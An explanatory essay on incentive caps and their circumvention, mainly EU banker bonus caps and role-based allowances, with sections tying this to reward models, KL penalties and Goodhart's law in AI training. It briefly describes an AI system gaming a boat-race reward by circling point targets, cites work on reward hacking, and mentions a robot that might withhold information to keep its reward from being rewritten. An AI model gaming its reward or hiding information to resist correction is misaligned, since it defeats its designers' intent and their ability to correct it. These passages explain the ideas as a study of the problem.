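# Incentive caps and how they are circumvented, in pay regulation and in AI training

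## What is an incentive cap, and who can get round it?

An incentive cap is a rule that stops a reward from rising beyond a set point, or penalises rewards above that point. In 2014, European Union rules began to limit a banker's bonus to at most twice fixed pay, the part of pay that does not depend on performance. The bank HSBC then announced a "fixed pay allowance" of £1.7 million for its chief executive, Stuart Gulliver, on top of a salary of about £1.2 million (Tadeo, 2014, *HSBC introduces pay allowances to sidestep EU cap*). The allowance counted as fixed pay, so it raised the maximum bonus he could receive under the rules.

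The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, gave the salary as £1.25 million and explained that the allowance would not count as a bonus because HSBC would pay it in shares every quarter, with no direct tie to performance. On those figures, the allowance raises the ceiling on Gulliver's bonus from £2.5 million to £5.9 million.

Governments cap the pay of bankers and executives, sales managers cap commission, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) cap the reward that steers a system's training or limit how far the training may go. They usually do so because they worry that the reward has grown strong enough to do harm. In *Does the bonus cap work?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka explain that the argument for regulating pay after the financial crisis of 2007–08 was that bankers collected a high bonus when a risky bet succeeded and paid no penalty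 when it failed. A cap reduces the gain from the bet. But a firm or a person who has reached a cap may still have money to pay out or effort to give. Relocation is the movement of pay, effort or selection into a channel that the cap does not cover.

### Principals, agents and proxies

Economists call the party that wants something done the principal, and the party that earns a reward for doing it the agent. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) starts from the standard account, in which the principal delegates a task by offering a contract that ties payment to the outcome. A bank is the principal of its traders and an agent of its shareholders. A regulator who wants the bank to take fewer risks is not a party to either contract.

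A contract that stated the reward for every action in every circumstance would align the two parties perfectly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can rarely write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People cannot foresee every event, and a court could never verify some of what they care about. Principals therefore reward a proxy, which is something they can measure in place of what they want. A bank, for example, might reward a trader's profit for the year in place of its own long-run health. AI designers are in the same position. In an example from the paper, OpenAI rewarded a system with the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system scored highly by circling the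 targets that carried points, without finishing the race.

The harm a flawed proxy does depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a person, a firm or a training process selects for a higher score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an exam. Marks and understanding rise together by default, but students with a strong enough reason to want high marks may also cheat, which raises their marks without improving their understanding.

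This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the Bank had come to rely on a statistical relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates, which broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries, and the one that failed worst almost always used the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart made the point in a half-joking footnote to *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, reprinted in a 1984 collection. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, which says that any regularity observed in statistics "will tend to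 collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control things. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which the link between a goal and its proxy can fail. The simplest, which needs no bad faith, occurs when the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error. Picking the cases with the highest M then favors lucky cases as well as good ones, so G falls short of M by a predictable margin that widens as selection gets stricter. Strong selection can also push a system into a range where the relationship between M and G never held. An intervention by the regulator can break the relationship, and so can an agent with goals of its own.

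These effects matter more as more power goes into raising the proxy, so a cap looks like a natural remedy. By reducing what the agent can gain from a higher proxy score, the cap is meant to prevent overoptimization, which is raising the score past the point where the true objective stops improving or starts to fall.

### Reward in AI training

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the system reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. The designer's rule assigns a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The system's policy determines which choice it makes at each temperature. At first the policy is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many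 rounds, training adjusts the policy towards the choices that brought reward, until the system switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

One common family of methods makes the adjustment with a short formula. Write θ for the numbers inside the system that fix its policy π, s for the situation and a for the action:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Ψ is a score for how well the action turned out, often relative to the average. Training makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Reward here only determines how training changes the policy. Unlike a worker with a wage, the system cannot save or spend it. If a cap gives two actions the same reward, training no longer favours the better one.

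A designer can write down the reward for a thermostat. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a question, so developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, often train a second model to supply the score. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, together with a record of which answer people preferred. From these comparisons a reward model learns to give each answer a score r, on the assumption that people prefer answer i to answer j with probability

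P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Equal scores correspond to an even chance, a lead of one point to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Lambert describes the reward model as a proxy objective because it is a learned substitute for human judgement. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a developer who wants to cap the score has to decide how high is enough.

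### Four kinds of cap

The simplest cap limits an amount. A shop might pay at most £2,000 in commission a month, or an AI developer might count a score only up to some maximum.

Other caps limit the ratio between two components of a reward. The EU bonus cap, for example, limits variable pay, the part that depends on performance, to 100% of fixed pay, or to 200% if shareholders approve. Harris and colleagues stress that it limits neither total pay nor the total bonus. If variable pay may be at most k times fixed pay, a bank can pay any total T by setting fixed pay to at least T/(1 + k). With k = 2, a package of £6 million needs at least £2 million of fixed pay.

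A tax penalty makes pay above a threshold more expensive without banning it. A government can let a company deduct pay from its taxable profit up to the threshold and refuse the deduction above it. If the tax rate on profit is 25%, each pound of pay below the threshold costs the company 75p after tax, and each pound above it costs the full pound.

The remaining kind leaves the reward alone and limits how far a process may optimize for it. When developers fine-tune a language model with human feedback, they start from a model that already has many abilities, and they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Training then maximizes

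average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its start, and Lambert notes that researchers think of the permitted distance as a "KL budget" to spend. Strictly, the penalty applies from the first step away and sets no ceiling, which makes it a closer relative of the tax than of the bonus rule. Stopping the training early is a cruder way to the same end.

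Karwowski and colleagues use a similar restraint to measure optimization pressure. In one of their two versions, they add a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random and define the pressure as e^−α, where α is the strength of the bonus. The pressure is close to 0 when the bonus far outweighs the reward and approaches 1 as the bonus shrinks to zero.

### Restructuring and redirection

There are two ways to get pay or effort round a cap, and they differ in who acts. In restructuring, whoever sets the reward changes its form. The agent often consents because they stand to gain, and the party who loses is an outside regulator. HSBC's allowance was an example of restructuring. For a simpler one, suppose a mother tells the grandfather that he may give her son no more than £2 for each goal he scores at football. The grandfather keeps to £2 a goal but adds £10 for turning up, and both he and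 the boy are content.

In redirection, the capped contract stays the same and the agent shifts its effort. Suppose a phone shop pays no commission after a salesperson's thirtieth sale of the month. On the 25th, having made thirty sales, she suggests that the next customer come back on the first of next month. The shop loses, and nobody there agreed to the delay.

Restructuring and redirection call for different remedies. In restructuring, both parties to the contract want the old pay package, so if a regulator blocks one form of pay, they can write another into the contract. An employer who faces redirection wrote the cap and can rewrite it, but has difficulty seeing what the agent is doing.

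Restructuring also carries over to AI less readily than redirection does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that people do not think of a machine and its designer as bargaining over the reward function in the way that humans bargain over a contract. A system in training is therefore not an obvious partner in restructuring, although its developer could play the bank's part if an outside authority imposed the limit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also raise the more remote possibility that a robot that predicts a rewrite of its reward might withhold information to preserve the existing one. Redirection requires no bargaining, only a gap between the stated reward and what the designer values. They call a system in that position "weakly strategic".

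### Channels of relocation

Reward and effort can leave a capped channel by five routes, and most of them are open to either party.

| Route | Restructuring by whoever sets the reward | Redirection by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Another component of reward | A bank raises salary in place of bonus | A manager at the bonus limit works for a promotion |
| Another time | An employer promises a payment for a later year | A salesperson holds a sale over to next month |
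| Another task | An employer starts to pay for a result that the cap leaves out | A worker gives the spare hours to a task that still pays |
| Another legal form | A company makes a loan and later forgives it | An employee does the extra work as a self-employed consultant |
| Another person or entity | A firm pays through an affiliate that the rule does not cover | A trader leaves for a hedge fund outside the rule |

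British banks used a change in legal form to get round the "corset", a limit on how fast they could increase their interest-bearing deposits. The limit, which grew out of a recommendation Goodhart made late in 1973, capped a quantity rather than a reward. Goodhart recalls that its first use "worked rather well", but when the authorities brought it back in 1976 the banks were better prepared, and business escaped through what he calls the "bill leak". In outline, a bank guaranteed a customer's short-term bill, an investor outside the banking system bought the bill, and the customer got the money without adding to the bank's deposits.

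Economic theory helps explain how agents get round a cap by switching to another task. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that agents with several duties distort their effort towards the ones that the principal can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI systems. A cap weakens the reward for a measured task, so the agent may shift effort to a duty it had neglected, or to something the principal does not want done at all.

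## When does capping one reward push effort into another?

A cap on one reward pushes effort into another task if the two tasks compete for the agent's time and the other task still brings some reward. The model behind this claim comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardized tests cover. Earlier models of incentives could not represent this concern because the agent in them had only one task, with one dimension.

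### Two tasks, one agent

In the model, an agent spreads effort over several tasks and bears a private cost that depends on how much effort goes to each task. The principal sees a noisy measure of some or all of the tasks, and pays a fixed sum plus a set rate for each measured unit. The agent adds effort to a task until the pay for a little more effort equals its added cost.

The effect of a cap depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Tasks are substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder, as when both draw on the same hours. They are complements if doing more of one makes the other easier. For example, a salesperson who studies a product to win new customers can also answer existing customers' questions.

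Suppose the salesperson puts effort e1 into winning new customers and e2 into keeping old ones, with

reward = a·e1 + b·e2

cost = ½(e1² + e2²) + γ·e1·e2

Here a and b are the rates of pay. The number γ is positive for substitutes, zero for independent tasks and negative for complements. Setting each rate of pay equal to the cost of a little more effort gives a = e1 + γ·e2 and b = e2 + γ·e1, and therefore

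e1 = (a − γb) / (1 − γ²)

e2 = (b − γa) / (1 − γ²)

Let a = 1 and b = 0.6, and suppose the employer then stops paying for e1 beyond 0.5. In all three cases below, the salesperson cuts e1 to exactly 0.5, because extra effort is worth the pay up to that point and earns nothing after it. Effort on old customers becomes b − 0.5γ.

| How the tasks interact | e1 before the cap | e1 after | e2 before the cap | e2 after |
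|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Independent (γ = 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Complements (γ = −0.5) | 1.73 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.85 |

Capping the reward for one task pushes effort into another only when the two tasks are substitutes, and even then only some of the effort moves. For each unit of effort the salesperson withdraws from new customers, they add half a unit to old ones, so total effort falls from 1.07 to 0.85. When the tasks are independent, the employer loses effort on new customers and gains none elsewhere. When they are complements, the cap also harms the uncapped task, because the salesperson now knows the product less well.

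A cap shifts effort to another activity only if that activity is also rewarded. If γ = 0.5 and b = 0, the salesperson does nothing for old customers before or after the cap, and effort on new ones drops from 1 to 0.5. At b = 0.4, the salesperson still ignores old customers before the cap but gives them 0.15 afterwards. A cap can therefore lead to an activity that was absent before it. The reward need not be money. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit, and that teachers would teach some higher-level skills without extra pay.

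### What the other task is worth

In the case of substitutes, with b back at 0.6 and a unit of e1 worth 1 to the employer, the cap removes 0.43 of e1, adds 0.22 of e2 and saves the salesperson effort that cost 0.23. The employer and the salesperson gain jointly if a unit of e2 is worth more than 0.925. If it is worth 1.2, twice what the employer pays for it, they gain 0.06. If it is worth only the 0.6 the employer pays, they lose 0.07. If e2 is harmful, such as pressing old customers to buy what they do not need, and costs 1 per unit, they lose 0.42.

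An employer can therefore use relocation on purpose. As Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, there are two ways to encourage a task: raise its own reward, or lower the reward for whatever competes with it. If nobody can measure the competing task, lowering the other reward is the only way left. They derive the best rate of pay for the measured task in that situation, assuming that the agent does some of both. With the cost function above it becomes

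best rate for e1 = (v1 − γ·v2) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − γ²))

where v1 and v2 are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure of e1. When the tasks are substitutes, the more the unmeasured task matters, the less the principal should pay for the measured one. With γ = 0.5 the best rate reaches zero once v2 is twice v1, even if the measure of e1 is perfect. For complements the conclusion reverses, and a valuable unmeasured task is a reason to pay more for the measured one.

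In their starkest example, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not care and courtesy, and the job is worth nothing without them. If the builder can move attention freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality will lead the builder to put all of it into finishing on time. The best contract is a flat fee, under which the builder is content to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks.

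A lower rate weakens a reward throughout, while a cap leaves it at full strength up to a threshold and removes it completely above, but some of the same advice applies to both. An employer who weakens the main reward has more reason to restrict what else workers may do with their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why an office might ban personal calls for staff on a fixed wage but tolerate them from a salesperson on commission. An employer can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the first set doesn't draw effort away from the second.

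Some patterns in business fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise holders kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. But firms chose these arrangements themselves, and firms that pay differently may differ in other ways too, so these patterns don't show what happens when someone imposes a cap.

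### A regulator writes one term and the bank writes the rest

The salesperson responds to a cap by shifting effort to work that is still rewarded. A cap on bankers' bonuses can also lead the bank to restructure their pay, since the bank may want the conduct the regulator is trying to stop.

Hakenes and Schnabel (2014) argue in *Bank Bonuses and Bailouts* that expected bailouts can lead shareholders to reward managers for gambling. Shareholders collect the gains from a successful gamble but can lose no more than they invested. Lenders would normally restrain a bank by charging it more for taking more risk, but they stop if they expect the state to rescue it. Shareholders then offer the manager a steeper bonus.

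In the 2012 working paper, Hakenes and Schnabel model this with a bank whose assets return a high amount, a medium amount or nothing. The manager can take risks, which makes both extremes more likely without changing the average return. They can also exert effort, which makes the high return more likely and the zero return less likely. Both are burdensome for the manager. The shareholder pays a bonus only after a high return. After a zero return, the bank has no money to pay the manager and cannot charge the manager either, and paying for a medium return would discourage the risk that the shareholder wants. The bonus is the manager's only pay, and risk and effort both rise in proportion to it, so a cap reduces both.

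Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on whether the bonus affects risk-taking or effort more. Hakenes and Schnabel conclude that a cap raises welfare once expectations of a bailout are strong enough, and they recommend caps especially for banks too important to fail. But in some cases even a certain bailout isn't enough. One set of their diagrams uses returns of 1.4 and 1.2 on assets of 1, and gives risk and effort the same cost parameter. At those values, a cap raises welfare only if the bank owes more than 2.1 to lenders who ignore its risk, which is over twice its assets. A cap would therefore do harm in that example. It helps when the manager can increase risk much more easily than effort.

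Harris and colleagues object that a bonus cap in this model, unlike the EU's rule, also limits the total reward for taking risk, and that the bank cannot adjust the rest of the contract. The first objection is right. The second holds for the version above but not for another version in the paper, where the manager can owe the bank money. There, the shareholder charges the manager for a medium return, which makes a gamble still more attractive. If a cap lowers the bonus, the shareholder must also reduce the charge, or the manager will leave. This adjustment reinforces the cap, because a smaller charge weakens the temptation to gamble.

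A simulation on the World Economic Forum's website (2015) also supports caps. It models how restrictions on bonuses before the financial crisis would have affected risk-taking by the chief executives of US banks. A cap could have reduced their risk-taking substantially, while deferring bonuses would have made no material difference unless banks paid bonuses more than once a year.

### Pay moves into salary or perks

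Competition for staff gives banks a different motive for steep bonuses. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) models employees who do one task that the firm can measure, such as earning trading profits, and one that it cannot, such as looking after long-run risk, which they do out of conscience. Firms cannot tell in advance who is most productive at the measured task, but a high bonus rate appeals most to those people because they would earn the most from it. Firms therefore raise the rate to attract and keep them, and it ends up above the level that balances the two tasks. No firm lowers its rate alone, because the employees who are best at the measured task would leave.

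If the bonus is the firms' only means of sorting staff, a cap set at the balanced rate restores the best possible outcome. Firms then compete by offering higher fixed pay instead. This shift from bonus to salary does not defeat the cap, because the aim was to weaken the incentive to favour the measured task, and salary does not restore that incentive. A cap below the balanced rate does harm again, because it gives staff too little incentive to work on the measured task.

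The result changes if firms can also attract able staff with perks. Bénabou and Tirole mention permission to sit on other companies' boards, private practice for doctors, consulting for academics, and easier terms for quitting. These perks are worth less to the employee than they cost the firm. Suppose a perk that costs a dollar is worth 80 cents to an able employee and 50 cents to anyone else. If the firm gives it in place of 80 cents of salary, it wastes 20 cents on each able employee. But the able employees' package is now worth 30 cents less to everyone else, so the firm can pay each of the others 30 cents less without their asking for that package. The switch saves the firm money if it has more than two of the others for every three able employees. In that case any binding cap makes matters worse, because the waste on perks outweighs the better balance of effort.

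A cap on total earnings has the same problem, according to Bénabou and Tirole. A small tax on total earnings works better and, in their model, always improves welfare. The tax narrows the gap between what able and less able staff would earn from the same contract, so firms rely less on steep bonuses to tell the two groups apart. While the tax stays small, firms also have no reason to turn to perks.

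Thanassoulis (2012), in *The Case for Intervening in Bankers' Pay*, also starts from competition for staff, but finds that moving pay from bonuses to salary can make a bank more likely to fail. Bankers in this model don't need a bonus to make them work. Banks prefer bonuses because they shrink when investments do badly, which is when banks can least afford to pay. Suppose a bank has assets of £100 billion and debts of £90 billion, and expects its assets to grow to £110 billion. It could promise its staff 5% of its final assets, an expected £5.5 billion, or a fixed £5.5 billion. The bank fails if its assets end below £94.7 billion with the percentage, or below £95.5 billion with the fixed sum.

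Competition for staff adds to the risk of failure, because each bank has to match what the next-largest one would offer for its team, and the rival that bids up the price does not bear the extra risk. Thanassoulis therefore recommends a mild cap on the share of its balance sheet that a bank may spend on bonuses. A smaller bank has to offer a larger share of its assets to match a given sum, so it reaches the cap first. To bid higher it would have to add fixed pay, which is risky, so it bids less. The larger bank can then keep its staff for less money and still pay them entirely in bonuses. A strict cap has the opposite effect because it forces the larger bank to add fixed pay too.

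The benefit of the mild cap seems modest. In the 2011 working paper's numerical example of fifteen banks, the cap lowers the fourth-largest bank's risk of default by 0.45% of its previous level, though Thanassoulis considers this a lower bound. He also argues that the EU's then-proposed rule tying each banker's bonus to salary would increase risk by encouraging banks to pay high wages that would not fall in a bad year.

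In both models, a cap on bonuses can raise salaries. Bénabou and Tirole's firms run no risk of default, so a larger salary bill only costs them money. In Thanassoulis's model, a larger salary bill raises the risk of default, and weaker bonuses don't improve conduct because no one neglects unmeasured tasks to begin with. A real bank could see both better conduct and a higher risk of default, and neither model gives the relative size of these effects.

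### The bonus changes shape

A bank can also keep salary unchanged and restructure the bonus within the cap. Thanassoulis and Tanaka (2018), in *Optimal pay regulation for too-big-to-fail banks*, study an executive who chooses between a safe project and a risky one and whose pay depends on the bank's market value. An expected bailout lets the bank borrow cheaply even if the executive chooses the risky project, which raises the value of the bank's shares. Ordinary pay linked to the share price is then enough to make the executive choose that project.

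Shareholders can undo the effect of clawback, the recovery of pay that someone has already received, by increasing the bonus for a higher bank value. Suppose a safe project would make the bank worth £10 billion and a risky one £11 billion, with a one-in-five chance that the risky one later ruins the bank. An executive who earns a thousandth of the bank's value gets £10 million for choosing the safe project or £11 million for the risky one. If the regulator can take back the whole £11 million after a failure, the risky project is worth only £8.8 million to the executive on average, so the executive chooses the safe one. But the shareholders can rewrite the bonus to pay £10 million at the lower value and £14 million at the higher one. The risky project is then worth £11.2 million on average, so the executive chooses it despite the clawback.

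Economists call such a bonus convex, meaning that it rises more than in proportion to the bank's value. Share options are one way to create it. In the 2016 version of their working paper, Thanassoulis and Tanaka find that shareholders can completely undo a clawback rule by making pay more convex. The rule leads the executive to the socially best choice only if the regulator also limits how convex the pay may be. Paying the executive partly in the bank's debt does not help, because informed investors have already priced the risk into the debt by the time the executive receives it.

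Harris and colleagues, who include Tanaka, report that a bonus cap does not prevent the reshaping either. This may be because the redrawn bonus is still legal. In the example above, a salary of £7 million and a limit of twice salary allow a bonus of up to £14 million. Thanassoulis and Tanaka say their results differ from Hakenes and Schnabel's because the two models allow different numbers of pay levels. If pay can take only two values, capping the bonus, flattening it and making it less convex are equivalent. These changes have different effects once pay can vary continuously with the bank's value, so a bank can obey the cap while making the bonus rise more steeply just below it.

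### What it costs the bank to adjust

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) offers a way to judge any rule of this kind, although it is about the timing of bonuses, not caps. The rules it studies cover material risk takers, the bank employees whose decisions can significantly affect the bank's risk. Barclays alone had 1,641 of them in 2017. In the model, a manager works to keep the bank safe, but nobody else can see how hard the manager works. Shareholders choose how much care to encourage, and a regulator then requires them to pay the bonus later than they would like.

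Shareholders can still get any level of care they want by changing the size of the bonus or replacing part of it with base pay, but the rule makes some levels more expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore treat it as a tax on the conduct that shareholders choose to encourage. The rule pushes the bank towards care if it adds, say, £3 million to the cost of a contract that produces carelessness and £1 million to the cost of one that produces care, but towards carelessness if those figures are reversed.

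Requiring a moderate delay in bonus pay reliably helps when managers have good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the total value of the package, so shareholders who want more care can only get it by paying later, when there is more evidence of how well the manager did. Contracts that do this already satisfy the rule, so the extra cost falls on contracts that pay sooner. A long delay always backfires, because more care requires a bigger bonus, and a bigger bonus is more expensive to postpone. Adding a clawback rule for bonuses does not prevent this, because banks competing for managers can convert part of the bonus into base pay. Hoffmann and colleagues find that clawback can prevent the backfire only if it also covers base pay.

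The same test applies to models of bonus caps. The freedom to adjust other terms defeats a cap only when those terms can restore the incentive the cap removed, at a price the bank is willing to pay. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, shareholders have no cheap substitute for the bonus, so the cap makes it more expensive to encourage gambling. In Thanassoulis and Tanaka's, shareholders can restructure the bonus without losing profit, so the cap has no effect. In Bénabou and Tirole's, the outcome depends on the price of perks. The EU's rule left banks free to raise salaries, which does not restore the incentive, and to restructure bonuses below the cap, which can restore it.

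## How did banks pay their staff after the EU capped bonuses?

Large British banks raised fixed pay, which the cap did not limit. When a material risk taker's bonus came close to the EU limit, their fixed pay grew faster the next year, mostly through an allowance. Their total pay grew about as fast as that of colleagues further from the limit. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, found this in the pay records that six banks reported to their regulator between 2014 and 2019.

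### The rule and its aim

The cap is part of the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). It limits variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, but a member state may set a lower limit or let shareholders raise it to 200%. Raising it requires a 66% majority if at least half the shares are represented in the vote and 75% otherwise, and staff who stand to gain may not vote their own shares. Member states may also let banks count up to a quarter of variable pay at a discount if the banks defer it for at least five years. The directive forbids banks to use "vehicles or methods" that help them avoid the rules on variable pay.

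The European Union's stated aim for the ratio, in the Directive's preamble, was to avoid "excessive risk taking". The rule covers material risk takers, who made up 2.34% of bank staff on average in 2014, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the remuneration rules under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2016). Most of them had not been earning bonuses above the limit before it took effect.

In *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union* (2013), the economist Kevin Murphy traces the cap to a proposal that a European Parliament committee made in June 2010. Negotiators dropped it within weeks in favour of rules on deferring bonuses. The committee revived the proposal in May 2012 by 42 votes to 1, and in August the Parliament rejected a compromise that would have capped bonuses at three times fixed pay for board members and five times for everyone else. In February 2013 the Parliament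 and the member states agreed to cap bonuses at the level of fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' consent. The rule first applied to bonuses that banks paid in early 2015 for work done in 2014.

The choice between the 100% and 200% limits mattered a great deal. Murphy compiled the pay of chief executives at the world's most important banks and found that variable pay at the median EU bank was 1.8 times fixed pay in 2010, well over the lower limit but within the higher one. Barclays and HSBC exceeded both limits in 2011, with ratios of 3.7 and 3.6. By November 2015 nearly all member states allowed the higher limit, but banks in only 15 of them had used it, according to figures the law firm Plesner reported in *EBA publishes benchmarking report on the use of higher ratios* (2015).

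### What Murphy predicted

Murphy expected the cap to fail in its aim. He argued that a worldwide market sets the pay of the best investment bankers, so EU banks would have to raise fixed pay to make up for smaller bonuses. That would leave them with a wage bill they could not cut in a bad year, a danger Thanassoulis had also identified. Murphy predicted that bonuses would respond less to performance, that the most able bankers would leave for firms outside the rule, and that the cap would encourage bad risks and discourage good ones.

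The prediction about risk rests on an example. A banker earns a salary of €100,000 plus 1% of any profit. To comply with a bonus cap of 100% of salary, the bank raises the salary to €300,000 and pays 1% only on profit between €20 million and €50 million, so the bonus stops at €300,000. Both contracts pay the same for profits in that range. Suppose the banker expects to make €20 million and could take a gamble with an even chance of adding €10 million or losing €15 million. Under the old contract, the banker would refuse, because pay would either rise by €100,000 or fall by €150,000. The new contract offers the same gain, but pay cannot fall below the €300,000 salary, so the banker would accept even though the gamble loses money on average.

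When the expected profit is €50 million, the same contract discourages a gamble worth taking. Before the change, a gamble with an even chance of adding €20 million or losing €10 million would have earned the banker €200,000 or cost them €100,000. After the change, the banker gains nothing if the gamble succeeds and still loses €100,000 if it fails.

The second half of the example holds for any bonus that has reached its limit. The first half depends on Murphy's assumption that the bonus starts only at a profit of €20 million, which the EU rule does not require. The bank could instead pay 0.6% of all profit up to €50 million. The bonus would still stop at €300,000, but the banker would now refuse the bad gamble, which would either add €60,000 to the bonus or take €90,000 from it. The bank would pay more in middling years. At a profit of €20 million, for example, the banker would earn €420,000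 instead of €300,000. A finance industry body, the Global Financial Markets Association, commissioned Murphy's report, though he states that the views are his own.

Murphy also predicted that EU banks would get round the rule by stretching the meaning of fixed pay and by raising or lowering salaries according to the previous year's performance. Some US banks had stretched the meaning of salary in a similar way after Congress restricted bonuses at bailed-out banks in 2009. They paid staff in "salarized shares", which counted as salary because employees could not lose them, but which employees could not sell immediately.

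### How much pay moves out of reach

A hypothetical banker has a salary of £400,000 and a bonus of £1.6 million, four times fixed pay. If the bank left the salary unchanged, a bonus limit of 200% of fixed pay would cut the bonus to £800,000 and total pay to £1.2 million. If the bank raised fixed pay to £667,000, a third of the original total, the banker would still receive the full £2 million.

Bonuses and fixed pay carry different risks for the banker. Sakalauskaite and Harris describe British rules that required banks to defer at least 60% of a bonus above £500,000 and to pay at least half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments. A bank could cancel the deferred part before paying it (malus) or take back what it had already paid (clawback), but it could do neither with fixed pay.

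| | Before the cap | Limit of 200% | Limit of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | £400,000 | £667,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Bonus, open to malus or clawback | £1,600,000 | £1,333,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Least the bank must defer | £960,000 | £800,000 | £600,000 |
| Least it must pay in shares | £800,000 | £667,000 | £500,000 |

With a limit of 200%, £267,000 of the banker's pay is no longer subject to malus and clawback, and with a limit of 100%, £600,000 is not. The banker also costs more in a bad year, because the bank owes at least £667,000 even if it pays no bonus, up from £400,000. The law firm Skadden (2014) noted that banks and some governments, above all the British one, made both complaints about the cap.

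The European Commission replied that banks could use malus and clawback far more than they did while staying within the limit. By 2016 they had deferred more of their bonuses than the law required, but they rarely cancelled or recovered any. This only partly answers the complaint, because the threat of losing a bonus can deter misconduct even if banks seldom carry it out. The Commission had a stronger case on costs, since the fixed pay of all material risk takers at most of the banks examined came to less than 5% of administrative costs and less than 1% of the bank's own funds.

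### Allowances that counted as fixed pay

Salaries are hard to cut once raised, so many banks introduced "role-based allowances", which were meant to count as fixed pay but still be easy to cut. HSBC's payment to its chief executive was one of these. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, investigated the allowances in 2014 at the Commission's request. Supervisors in six of the 28 member states reported such allowances, and the EBA obtained details from 39 institutions in four countries.

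Banks typically set out the allowance in a letter that the employee countersigned. It depended on the person's role, seniority or value to the bank, and banks usually granted it for a year. They could raise, reduce or cancel it at their discretion, and often stopped paying it once the employee gave or received notice. Where national law allowed, it did not count towards a pension. Some banks paid it partly or wholly in shares. The EBA (2014) observed that banks gave these allowances to a few selected people, in particular those whose bonuses would otherwise have exceeded the limit.

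The EBA illustrated the effect with a bonus of three times salary. If the salary is £100,000 and the bonus £300,000, replacing £33,000 of the bonus with an allowance brings the package within a 200% limit, and replacing £100,000 brings it within a 100% limit. The total stays at £400,000 in both cases.

On 15 October 2014, in its *Opinion on the use of allowances*, the EBA concluded that many of these payments were variable pay under another name. The Directive recognises only two categories, it reasoned, so an allowance that isn't fixed must be variable. To count as fixed, an allowance had to meet several conditions:

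- The bank sets the amount and the conditions in advance and makes them clear to staff.
- The payment lasts as long as the person holds the role.
- The bank cannot withdraw it, subject to national law.
- It gives no incentive to take risks.

An allowance failed these tests if the bank could cut it at will, if it ran for a year regardless of whether the person stayed in the job, or if it ended when they handed in their notice. Some banks had written that they would review allowances in light of economic conditions. The EBA treated economic conditions as a proxy for performance, because a bank's results tend to follow the economy. It added that staff who expected to lose an allowance in a downturn might take more risk to protect it. National supervisors had until 31 December 2014 to make banks reclassify allowances that failed the tests.

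The allowances failed the tests because banks could cut them, but cutting them in a bad year also spared banks some of the cost of fixed pay that worried Murphy and Thanassoulis. By insisting that fixed pay be permanent, the EBA stopped banks from using such allowances to get round the cap. Banks could still give staff a real increase in fixed pay, but that pay became harder to cut.

Banks could keep their allowances if they gave up discretion over them. The EBA had found a few banks that already paid a set amount for as long as someone stayed in the same role, and it had no objection in principle to that design. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The EU Bonus Cap* (2014), expected redesigned allowances to still allow larger bonuses under the cap without adding to pensions, life insurance or severance pay. A bank could also withdraw them when an employee changed roles.

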